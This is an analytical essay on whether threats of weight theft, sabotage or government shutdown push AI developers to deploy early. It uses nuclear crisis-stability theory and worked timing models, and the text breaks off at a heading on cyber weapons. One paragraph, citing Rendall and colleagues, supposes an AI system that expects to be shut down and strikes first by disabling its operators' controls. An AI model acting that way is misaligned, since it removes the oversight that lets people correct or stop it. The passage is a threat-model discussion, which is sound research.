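# Use-it-or-lose-it pressure in AI: whether threats of theft, sabotage or shutdown hasten deployment

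## What "use it or lose it" means for an AI developer

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use something valuable early because someone else may soon take it away or destroy it. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where the owner of a missile that an enemy could destroy on the ground has a reason to fire first. Writers on AI policy apply it to a company that has trained a powerful AI system and may fear that spies will copy it, saboteurs will wreck it, or a government will forbid its use. The company may then put the system to work sooner, or with less supervision, than it otherwise would. Testing would probably suffer, because developers look for faults and dangerous abilities in the weeks or months between finishing a model and relying on it, and a threat of loss makes it riskier to wait that long.

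### Weights, deployment and autonomy

A thief would most want a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, describes the weights as a single computer file and treats obtaining that file as equivalent to training the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers publish their weights, so theft is a concern only for closed models, whose developers keep the file private and sell access over the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them attractive to attackers ranging from amateur hackers to states.

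Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by releasing it to the public, restricting it to selected partners, or using it only inside the company. A developer can therefore rush a deployment without releasing anything. Internal use may matter most, and it is easy to overlook because it needs no announcement and involves no customers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company uses its newest system to automate its own AI research while its staff are still unsure that the safeguards are sufficient. Employees come to trust the system because it produces useful scientific insights, progress speeds up, and the company loses control of the process.

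Autonomy is how much a system can do without a person approving each step. At the low end, a model proposes a code change and an engineer decides whether to accept it. At the high end, the model plans a line of research, runs the experiments and hands over the results. Developers have a commercial incentive to grant more autonomy even when there is no threat. Wasil and colleagues quote the essayist Gwern, who distinguished "tool" AI, where people approve and execute every action, from "agent" AI, which acts for itself. Gwern expected agents to outcompete tools because they are better at acting and also better at learning, since they can choose what to examine and which experiments to run. Any claim that a threat led a developer to grant autonomy has to account for this incentive.

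### What a thief, a saboteur and a government each take away

A thief copies a model, so its owner still has the model, the chips and the customers but loses its lead, the time a rival would need to match its best model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, make this point about states, arguing that stolen weights could keep China competitive with the United States even if China's own AI industry could not keep up. A developer can also lose its lead without having its weights stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A competitor can attempt this through ordinary paid access, and they think it could erase a substantial part of a developer's lead.

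The harm from a theft depends heavily on when it happens. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that the weights of a released model would fetch much money if freely available models are only a couple of months behind. But if a company is internally using an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast (Banerjee's hypothetical figure), a thief who copies that model can speed up their own research too. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, likewise see the theft of unreleased internal models as the real risk to American interests. A model is therefore most worth stealing between the end of training and its release, when a careful developer would be testing it.

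Releasing a model early gives the developer some exclusive use of it before a rival has it too, but does not protect the model file from theft. A developer whose main fear is distillation has a reason to release later, or to fewer people, because a competitor cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot query.

A saboteur damages or destroys the model, its data or the computers it needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several ways a state could do this. Planted or blackmailed insiders could tamper with weights, training data or the factories that make AI chips. Hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm covertly attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. Finished weights are probably the easiest to save because they can be backed up in several places, though each backup is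 another copy for a thief to find. Data centres and half-finished training runs are much harder to replace, so a developer could still have its model after an attack but no computers to run it on.

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure comes from the developer's expectation of loss, whatever an enemy is really planning. Covert sabotage doesn't make a company hurry if the company never learns of it, but a mistaken expectation of attack might.

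A government order takes away a developer's right to use its model but leaves everything else in place. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get approval at several points. One is before training starts, because a spy can steal a model as soon as it exists, even if no one has put it to use. A company that expected such a system, and expected to be denied approval, would have a reason to train or release its model before the system took effect. Much would depend on which developers the order covered. The leading company might keep its lead if the order stopped every developer at once, but if it stopped only one company, that company's rivals would catch up while its model sat idle.

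These categories do not match those used in other fields. Information security covers theft and sabotage together. Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term* quotes the American standards agency NIST, which defines information security as protection against "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". A lawful order is authorised, so better security does not protect against it. Strategists sometimes draw the line elsewhere. A comment posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the idea that states will deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and calls weight theft arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. That is fair for a state that cares only about relative power, but the difference is large for a developer deciding when to deploy, because it can still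 run its model after a theft and may not be able to after a successful act of sabotage.

### Telling the pressure apart from an ordinary race

Developers hurry for many reasons. The most common is fear that a rival will build a better system, which can arise even when nobody threatens to steal, sabotage or shut down their own. Bostrom (2017) described this pressure in an article on openness in AI development. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one, so pausing is no longer an option. The company in Wasil and colleagues' scenario likewise fears that if it declines to use its system internally, an incautious competitor will build something similar and overtake it.

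A developer faces use-it-or-lose-it pressure only if **the threat of theft, sabotage or shutdown makes it act earlier than it would with the same rivals but no such threat**. Here, "act" means deploying an AI system in any form or granting it any autonomy.

A hypothetical company has a nine-month lead over its nearest rival and wants six months for testing. If nothing interferes, it can finish testing and still release three months ahead. If its lead were only four months, it would have to shorten the testing or be overtaken. That is Bostrom's problem, and it fails the test for use-it-or-lose-it pressure. But suppose the lead is still nine months and the company believes that a spy will copy the weights in two months and that the rival will run them at once. The company then expects to lose exclusive use of the model in month two whatever it does. If it cuts testing short to benefit from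 the model before then, the case passes the test, because the company would have waited if it hadn't expected the theft.

The threat of theft can hasten deployment by setting a deadline, and this is use-it-or-lose-it pressure. A successful theft can also hasten deployment by leaving the company with a closer rival, but that is a different kind of pressure. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies tend to shrink the leader's lead, which matters because, in one model of technological races, a large lead makes the leader secure enough to spend resources on safety.

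The test is hard to apply because no company releases the same model both with and without a threat, and a company that wants to move fast for commercial reasons has good reason to cite foreign spies. Evidence would include a change of schedule soon after a new threat appeared, with no change in the competition, or internal records listing the threat as the reason.

A threat might also slow a developer down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world in which AI development stays slow because countries threaten to sabotage each other's progress, and in which the threat alone may be enough. Theft could discourage investment too. One reader of Ladish and Heim's essay wondered whether companies would spend less on large models if they expected thieves to erode any advantage the models brought. Both ideas are conjectures, but they point to conditions that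 are easy to miss in the nuclear phrase. A threat hastens use only if the developer can gain something worthwhile before the threat is carried out, and only if moving early does not itself provoke the other side to act.

### Early statements of the idea

The warning about AI that later risk lists repeat goes back to *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), a conference paper by two Cambridge researchers. In a passage on how AI could make conflict worse, the paper suggests that AI-related infrastructure may make war more tempting because it gives an enemy more to attack. Attacking data centres alone might do substantial harm, or there could be a "use-them-or-lose-them" dynamic around "powerful yet vulnerable military AI systems". The paper gives this dynamic half a sentence, with no worked example or evidence, and applies it to armies, not to companies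 deciding when to launch a product. A few paragraphs earlier, it warns that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to automate decisions prematurely. That is ordinary race pressure, which is easy to confuse with the use-them-or-lose-them dynamic.

Clarke and Whittlestone connect their worry to an older argument in Jacquelyn Schneider's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), written for the Washington think tank CNAS. Schneider's example is the SA-3 anti-aircraft missile system. With analogue radar, it had an advertised 0.5 probability of destroying its target, and a digital upgrade raised that to between 0.72 and 0.99. The upgrade also added software and network connections that attackers could break into, which the old radar hardly had. Schneider generalised this into a "capability-vulnerability paradox" with two incentives to strike first. The weaker side wants to cripple the networks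 that make its opponent strong. The stronger side knows it cannot fight well without those networks, so it has a reason to destroy the weaker side's means of attack first. This second incentive is use-it-or-lose-it pressure, and Schneider argues that it grows with an army's dependence on digital systems.

Later evidence supports that argument less than one might expect. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study on which Schneider also worked, put 580 players through a wargame that combined cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. Uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive for preemptive nuclear use. Overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons was the greater danger because it encouraged more aggressive plans. The result is evidence against the assumption that people rush whenever they feel exposed. However, players in a game risk nothing, and nuclear use is about the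 most extreme step anyone could take, so a company might still hurry a product launch under much weaker fears.

The idea has stayed mostly military since. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis, even if those worries were unjustified. They treat this as separate from the danger that racing states will cut corners on safety. Other writers use the phrase more loosely. Introducing an interview with Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, Luisa Rodriguez applies "use it or lose it" to the competitive pressure to take humans out of military decisions because machines are faster. By the test above, that is a race, because nobody in her account is about to lose a weapon.

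"Using it" also means something different for a developer than for an army. Once an army fires a missile, the enemy can no longer destroy it on the ground. A developer still has its model after deploying it, so a spy can still copy it, a saboteur can still attack the data centre that runs it, and a government can still order it switched off. By deploying early, the developer gains only what the model earns or discovers before one of these things happens.

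## Crisis stability: how vulnerable weapons create pressure to strike first

American strategists worked out the theory behind "use it or lose it" in the late 1950s, when bombers carried most of the country's nuclear weapons. They wanted to know how two governments that both preferred peace might still end up at war. They used the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even if it expects a conflict.

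### Bombers that could not survive an attack

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterring a surprise attack depends on how many bombers could still hit back afterwards, rather than how many a country owns beforehand. He called this the ability to strike second. Many commentators of the time assumed instead that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. Wohlstetter listed six obstacles, all of which a retaliating force had to overcome: it had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences, and destroy targets that might be in shelters.

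Wohlstetter disputed one journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He estimated that each bomber, even in a very strong shelter, had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Buying more bombers would not help much. A squadron with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy an unprotected squadron. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

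The United States was also about to place missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet weapons. Wohlstetter warned that these missiles could be very effective in a first strike even if they could never retaliate, and that Soviet leaders might not be able to tell what they were for. Such weapons are useful only to a side that fires early, and the other side can work this out. He compared two sides with such forces to gunfighters in an old Western duel, where only the one who shoots first has a reasonable hope of surviving.

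### How one side's fear feeds the other's

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the duel in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot first, and the burglar can see that too.

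Schelling asked whether calm, calculating people could fall into this trap. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack a value of *h*, being the victim of one −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. In his example *h* is 0.5, so neither side would attack if it felt safe. He then added a probability *P* that the other side attacks anyway because it is irrational, someone makes a mistake, or it secretly prefers war.

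A side that waits gets 1 if the other side holds back and −*h* if it does not. A side that attacks gets *h* if the other side holds back and 0 otherwise. Weighting these by their probabilities, waiting is better as long as

*P* < 1 − *h*

With *h* at 0.5, the limit is a 50% chance of attack. If *P* is 0.2, waiting is better, worth 0.7 against 0.4 for attacking. If *P* is 0.8, attacking is better, worth 0.1 against −0.2 for waiting. If the advantage of surprise is larger, with *h* at 0.9, the limit falls to 10%. The basic danger of vulnerable weapons is that they raise the reward for surprise, so a lower suspected chance of attack is enough to make striking first the better choice.

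The spiral does not appear in this version, however, because fears do not build on each other when both sides know the two probabilities. Either both probabilities are under the limit and neither side chooses to attack, or one is over it and both attack at once. A householder who can see that the burglar isn't frightened enough to shoot doesn't need to worry about what the burglar expects him to do.

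To get the spiral, Schelling needed people whose fear changes how likely they are to shoot, instead of leading them to a firm decision. Nervousness does this, and so does an imperfect warning system, even when the people running it are perfectly rational. Radar operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given radar, accepting weaker evidence makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. The spiral then goes like this:

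1. One side comes to think an attack is more likely, so it tells its operators to act on weaker evidence.
2. This makes it more likely to launch by mistake after a false alarm.
3. The other side now faces a greater danger of attack, although nobody's intentions have changed, and relaxes its own standard of evidence.
4. The first side now faces a greater danger too, and relaxes its standard again.

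Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. A fault that initially adds 3 points to one side's chance will end up adding 4 points to it and 2 to the other's. If each side reacts with nine-tenths of a point instead, the first side's increase grows from 3 points to almost 16. If each reacts with a full point or more, the process never settles.

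Each side's adjustment is sensible on its own, but together the adjustments leave both sides worse off. Schelling showed that if the two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately, and could agree only on identical warning systems, they would do best to agree to have none. That agreement is hard to enforce because neither side can see how much evidence the other's officers will demand in an emergency.

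### When no peaceful bargain exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, analyzed the problem as one of bargaining. War harms both sides, so there should normally be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. A large enough advantage in striking first can eliminate any such settlement.

Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p_f* if it strikes first and *p_s* if it strikes second, and war costs the two states *c_A* and *c_B*. By attacking first, A can expect *p_f* − *c_A*, so it will not keep to a deal that gives it less. B can expect 1 − *p_s* − *c_B* by attacking first, so it will not let A have more than *p_s* + *c_B*. No deal satisfies both when

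*p_f* − *p_s* > *c_A* + *c_B*

The table sets both costs at 0.1.

| A's chance of winning, striking first / second | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Peaceful deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Any share for A from 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Any share for A from 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | None |

In the last row, the advantage of going first is 0.3 and the combined losses from war are only 0.2. The two states could still sign a treaty giving A 0.55 and B 0.45. But A would expect 0.6 from a surprise attack and B would expect 0.5, so each would be tempted to break the treaty and would know the other was too. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because neither state can believably promise not to attack, even though the two can find a fair division.

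In the middle row a deal is still possible, but the range of possible deals has halved. Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War* likewise argues that first-strike advantages rarely exceed the costs of war, but that smaller advantages still narrow the room for agreement and so can contribute to wars with other causes.

Nuclear weapons seem to make the condition almost impossible to meet. The advantage of going first can never be greater than 1, so a deal always exists if each side considers the harm from nuclear war at least half as great as the value of the thing in dispute. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) explains why strategists still worried. Even a successful first strike would not save a state from terrible retaliation, but striking may seem the least bad choice if war already looks likely enough and going first has some benefit.

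Powell then showed that this reasoning is incomplete. He studied games that are completely stable even though going first brings an advantage, and identified four general conditions that together guarantee such stability. For example, suppose a state loses 80 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and 20 if it backs down. If it can only strike or wait, it will strike once it is confident that an attack is coming. If it can also back down, and believes that doing so would end the crisis, it will back down.

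Fearon's condition concerns preemptive attack, in which one side strikes because it believes the other is about to strike. In a preventive attack, one side strikes now because it expects the other to be stronger later. The political scientist Karl Mueller uses this distinction in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), and notes that preemptive war may be legal while merely preventive war usually is not. Powell (2006) traced both kinds of attack to the same commitment problem, in which large, rapid shifts of power can make bargaining break down. The shift comes from the first blow in a preemptive war and from the other side's growth in a preventive one.

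### Launch on warning and the case for forces that can wait

A government with vulnerable missiles can adopt a policy of launch on warning, which means firing them when its sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so leaders have only minutes to decide whether the report is true. The policy keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it also means that a false alarm can start a war. This is the most extreme form of the trade-off in Schelling's warning model.

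It matters a great deal whether an order can be taken back. Wohlstetter described the American "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on an uncertain warning but turned back unless they received a further order to attack, so they would come home even if the radios failed after a false alarm. If crews had instead been told to attack unless recalled, a single crew that missed the recall message could have started a war, and Wohlstetter thought repeated false alarms would make such an accident close to certain. A missile has no dependable recall, so he expected governments to demand much better evidence before firing one. That caution makes accidents less likely but also leaves the missile on the ground longer.

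The standard remedy is a survivable force, which can absorb an attack and still function, so its owner can wait. Militaries have tried concrete shelters, dispersal, mobile launchers and, above all, submarines. Schelling noted that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival. In his model, if a surprise attack succeeds only with probability *Q*, the limit on suspicion rises from 1 − *h* to 1 − *Qh*. If *h* is 0.9, reducing the chance of success from 100% to 50% raises the limit from 10% to 55%.

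Schelling concluded from this that a country should want its enemy's retaliatory weapons to be safe as well, because a frightened enemy may shoot. He thought the American navy had to look for methods of detecting submarines while hoping that no such method existed. He also concluded that more missiles could be safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to cut the survivors below 100. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400, so cheating on an arms agreement gets harder as the agreed numbers rise.

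To retaliate after an attack, a country needs surviving weapons and someone alive and in contact to order their use. Writing about American and Soviet command systems in the 1980s, Hermann reported that experts generally agreed stability would improve if both countries were confident that these systems, as well as the weapons, could survive an attack. Submarines, for example, are hard to find but also hard to communicate with. Wohlstetter thought that some protective measures made an accidental war somewhat more likely, namely higher alert, wider dispersal and more decentralised control, which can mean giving launch authority to subordinates.

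### How often fear of attack has started a war

History supports the theory less than its fame suggests. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of the 67 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1980 began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Striking first often has political drawbacks that the simple models leave out. In October 1973, for instance, Israel's government had a few hours' warning of an attack and decided not to strike first, partly to keep American support.

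A count of wars omits crises in which fear nearly led to war, as well as early moves short of attack. Van Evera's wider category of "first-move advantages", in *Causes of War*, includes the benefit of mobilising an army first. A government that calls up its troops for fear of being caught unready has been hurried by the other side, even if it never attacks first.

Preemptive wars may also be rare because the danger is so obvious. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the chance of conventional war. Leaders who know that a small fight could escalate to nuclear war have a good reason not to start one. If that is right, some crises that could have set off Schelling's spiral never began, so the rarity of preemptive wars doesn't show that the spiral is harmless. Reiter's count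 is still strong evidence against the claim that vulnerable armies usually strike first.

### What writers on AI and war expect

Most of this literature is about states, and in most of it the AI project is something a rival might attack. The main disagreement is over whether AI would again put nuclear powers in a position where each gains an advantage by striking first.

In an essay for the RAND collection, Fearon says he thinks a planned disarming first strike is unlikely even if AI improves the odds somewhat. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, with no way to rehearse the whole operation, and the defender could add decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis, and he recommends making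 retaliatory forces sturdier. He also suggests that cyberattacks could have a mildly calming effect, because a government that cannot be sure its own systems are clean will be less confident about starting any complicated operation.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum post, starts from Fearon's 1995 paper but is more pessimistic. It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the attacker aims to stop a rival from becoming overwhelmingly strong later, the war would be preventive in Mueller's terms.

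Mueller also considers preventive attack the most relevant route from an AI race to war. His essay gives more weight to what leaders believe than to what the technology can do. Even if Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a government that believes otherwise could still attack. Mueller does not treat such an attack as inevitable, however. China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first and then copy them, which would make an attack counterproductive.

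Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why a state might not attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

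### Whether deploying an AI system is like a first strike

A first strike reduces the enemy's power to hurt the attacker, which is why the chance of winning in Fearon's model depends on who goes first. But spies who have a 30% chance of copying a chatbot before its release probably have about a 30% chance afterwards. The first-strike advantage, *p_f* − *p_s*, is therefore close to zero, and an advantage of zero cannot outweigh any drawback. Any pressure to profit from the model before it is stolen would exist even if the spies never reacted to anything the company did.

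The AI case also lacks the spiral in which each side's fear of attack increases the other's. If a security team mistakes ordinary network traffic for a break-in and the company launches early, testing suffers. But the launch does not make spies fear an attack, so they have no new reason to hurry.

The nuclear comparison understates the danger for AI in one way, though. Preemptive war is rare partly because it kills so many people and damages the reputation of whoever starts it. Releasing a product a few months early has no comparable consequences, and customers and investors may reward it. The rarity of preemptive wars is therefore weak evidence that developers will stay patient. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can still withdraw it, much as the air force could recall its bombers, but it can no more recall published weights than the air force could recall a missile.

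Deployment resembles a first strike when it weakens whoever might steal, sabotage or shut down the AI. The clearest case is a model that is good at hacking. A government that expected sabotage could use such a model to disable the saboteurs' computers, or the rival AI project they were working for. Going first would then improve the government's chances, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to attack before the model was ready. Using the same model to repair weaknesses in one's own systems is closer to building a stronger missile silo, since it protects the owner without threatening anybody.

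Using a model internally to speed up AI research is a harder case. It could put the developer so far ahead that an old stolen copy would be worth little, though it would not directly disarm a rival. A rival government that expected such a lead might attack to prevent it, and the developer, expecting the attack, would have a reason to start this use sooner. Each side's fear would then feed the other's, as in Schelling's spiral, although the rival's motive would be preventive.

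The more a short head start is worth, the stronger this loop would be. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Fearon notes that even brilliant weapon designs have to pass through factories, supply chains and thousands of organisational decisions before they change the military balance. If both points hold, a few months of early use would rarely be worth provoking an attack. These points are less reassuring for research done entirely on computers, where developers can use new ideas much sooner because they don't need a factory.

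Rendall and colleagues also describe a version in which the AI system is itself one of the duellists. People might fear that a system with its own goals was about to gain the upper hand, and the system might expect them to shut it down. Both could then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. This fits Schelling's burglar more closely than any product launch does, because a system that disabled its operators' controls would remove their power to switch it off. The scenario assumes that the system can plan against its operators and has some reason to avoid being switched off. It would also put the operators under pressure to shut the system down before they were sure it was dangerous.

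## How the threat of loss changes the best time to deploy

Each extra month of testing makes a new AI system safer to use, but someone might take the system away during that month. A simple timing model shows how a developer might weigh that benefit against that risk. Its numbers are invented, so whether a threat moves deployment earlier or later matters more than the exact dates.

### When deployment ends the threat

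Suppose a developer deploys its system in month *t* and collects the whole benefit, *B*, at once. Deployment also carries an expected accident cost, which starts at *D* and falls at a constant proportional rate *k* as testing finds faults, so in month *t* it is *D*·e^(−*kt*). An accident means anything that goes wrong because the system wasn't ready, and the cost covers only what the developer itself expects to pay.

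Delay hurts the developer in two ways. First, the developer values later gains less than immediate ones, discounting them at a rate *r*. Some of that impatience may come from competition, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where a winner-takes-all prize shrinks the value of waiting. Second, the developer faces a hazard rate *h*, the chance per month of losing everything, given that the loss has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies hazard rates to AI catastrophes and explains how they add up over time. A hazard of 0.2 a month for five months adds up to 1, so the chance of loss is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

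The plan to deploy in month *t* is then worth

e^(−(*r* + *h*)*t*) × (*B* − *D*·e^(−*kt*))

Waiting a little longer reduces the accident cost by *k*·*D*·e^(−*kt*) a month. It also costs the developer a fraction *r* + *h* of what deployment is worth, which is *B* − *D*·e^(−*kt*). The best moment to deploy is when the gain from waiting has fallen to the level of the loss. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

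best *t* = (1/*k*) · ln[*D*(*k* + *r* + *h*) / (*B*(*r* + *h*))]

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Let *B* be 100, *D* 150, *k* 0.5 and *r* 0.05. At the start, the expected harm from an accident is larger than the benefit, but testing reduces that harm by about 39% a month. With no threat, the developer deploys after 5.6 months. With a hazard of 0.05 a month, it deploys after 4.4 months, and with a hazard of 0.2, after 3.0. The expected harm the developer accepts rises from about 9 to 17 and then 33.

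With a hazard of 0.2, this developer does better by hurrying. Deploying at 3.0 months is worth about 31 on average, while keeping to the original date is worth about 22 because there is a two-in-three chance that the system will be gone by then. People outside the company might prefer it to wait, since they would bear any harm from accidents that the developer left out of *D*. But however large the hazard, the developer never deploys in the first 0.8 months, when its losses from accidents would exceed its gains.

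The accident cost at the chosen date is *B*(*r* + *h*)/(*k* + *r* + *h*). This does not depend on *D*, so if a system is half as dangerous to begin with, the developer deploys it 1.4 months earlier and accepts the same accident cost.

Binder (2021) describes a related problem in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. The best time to deploy a superintelligent system in this model is when the proportional rate at which waiting improves the chance of success has fallen to the background rate of extinction. A government that fears nuclear war will judge its own background risk to be higher than humanity's, so it will accept a more dangerous system. Publishing a new safety technique could then increase the overall danger by making a system just safe enough for such a government to deploy, even though humanity would do better to wait.

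The most uncertain number is *k*, the speed at which testing reduces accident costs. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. In Gan's main scenario, which is based on judgments by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, halving the danger of catastrophe takes 2.9 months even if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety. The timing model above uses a halving time of 1.4 months. If *k* is 0.25, which is close to Gan's pace, the three dates become 8.8, 6.6 and 4.4 months. The developer facing the highest hazard then accepts an accident cost of 50 instead of 33, so a threat does more harm when safety work is slow.

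A hazard rate suits a threat that could arrive in any month. Other threats have a known date, such as a new rule that takes effect on a set day, and Gan treats a developer's lead over a rival as a fixed limit on delay. This developer already planned to deploy at 5.6 months, so a loss that was certain to come in month eight would not hurry it, but one that was certain to come in month four would make it deploy just before then.

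### When the threat continues after deployment

So far the developer has been safe as soon as it deploys, which is seldom true of AI systems. Suppose instead that the system earns *b* = 5 a month from deployment until the loss, and that the hazard is the same before and after. Without a threat, this income is worth *b*/*r*, or 100, exactly as before. With one, it is worth *b*/(*r* + *h*), which is 50 at a hazard of 0.05 and only 20 at a hazard of 0.2. The best date becomes

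best *t* = (1/*k*) · ln[*D*(*k* + *r* + *h*) / *b*]

The hazard now appears only in the numerator, so a greater threat makes the best date later.

| Hazard per month | Best date if deployment ends the threat | Accident cost accepted | Best date if the threat continues | Accident cost accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 months | 9 | 5.6 months | 9 |
| 0.05 | 4.4 months | 17 | 5.8 months | 8 |
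| 0.2 | 3.0 months | 33 | 6.2 months | 7 |

A month's delay costs the developer 5 in lost income whether or not anyone is threatening it, so the threat gives it no extra reason to hurry. The threat does give it a small reason to wait, because the developer takes on the accident cost when it deploys and avoids that cost if the loss comes first.

Many real cases will fall in between. With a hazard of 0.2 before deployment, the threat brings the best date forward only if deploying cuts the hazard by at least a third, to about 0.13. Early income can also bring the date forward. If about 63% of the income arrived in the first month, and the same share of the remainder arrived in each later month, the best date at a hazard of 0.2 would be 3.4 months, even though the threat continued after deployment.

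A threat of loss hastens deployment when deploying removes much of the threat, or when the system yields most of its value quickly. Selling access to a chatbot usually meets neither condition. Using a system internally to speed up AI research may meet the second, because a few weeks of use could produce ideas that the developer keeps even after losing the system.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a formula with the same feature, although the threat there is ordinary death. Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would give people now alive the longest expected lives. Launch might kill everyone, with a probability that starts at *p*₀ and falls with safety work, but a successful launch reduces the yearly death rate from *m*₀ to *m*₁. Writing *k* for the rate of safety progress, as above,

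best *t* = (1/*k*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The difference *m*₀ − *m*₁ is how much launching superintelligence lowers the annual death rate. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, so people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the launch risk starts at 50% and halves each year, the best delay is 3.9 years. The best delay would be 4.8 years if launch only halved the death rate, and it grows without limit as the reduction approaches zero.

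Bostrom also doubts that safety work proceeds at a constant rate. Progress may be fastest in the first weeks or months after a system exists, when researchers can first test it, and slow down once they have fixed the easiest problems. If so, a mild threat that shortens the end of the testing period does limited damage, but a severe one that cuts into that early period does much more.

### When accidents happen matters too

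The slight delay in the table depends on the assumption that the developer bears all the harm from accidents at the moment of deployment. That is reasonable if the main fear is a single disaster soon after launch, or the irreversible release of a dangerous ability. But the harm from many accidents builds up over time, as a faulty system makes repeated mistakes.

Suppose these costs start at 7.5 a month for an untested system and end if the developer loses the system, and that safety work stops at deployment. The best dates are then 5.6, 4.4 and 3.0 months again, even though the threat continues after deployment. Testing lowers the costs in every later month of use, and the threat reduces how many such months the developer can expect. But if the developer can keep fixing the system just as fast after deployment, it should deploy at about 0.8 months, when income first exceeds the running accident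 costs, regardless of the threat. A developer that can repair its system while people use it therefore has less reason to let a threat change its schedule, though it may deploy early anyway.

### When a theft takes only part of the value

All these calculations assume that the developer loses everything. A shutdown order may come close to this, but a theft leaves the developer with a working system.

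Suppose again that deployment ends the threat, and that thefts occur at a rate of 0.2 a month until then. Each theft removes a quarter of what deployment is still worth to the owner after accident costs. This affects timing as much as a hazard of 0.05 a month with total loss, so the best date is 4.4 months instead of 3.0. In general, the effective hazard is the theft rate multiplied by the share of value that each theft removes.

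This assumes that accident costs shrink along with the benefit, which probably overstates the case for haste. A faulty system can do as much damage after a theft as before. If each theft removes a quarter of the benefit but leaves accident costs unchanged, the best date fixed in advance is about 4.7 months, because the owner would be taking the same risk for a smaller benefit. Theft should therefore usually hasten deployment less than an equally likely total loss would.

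### When to use a cyber weapon

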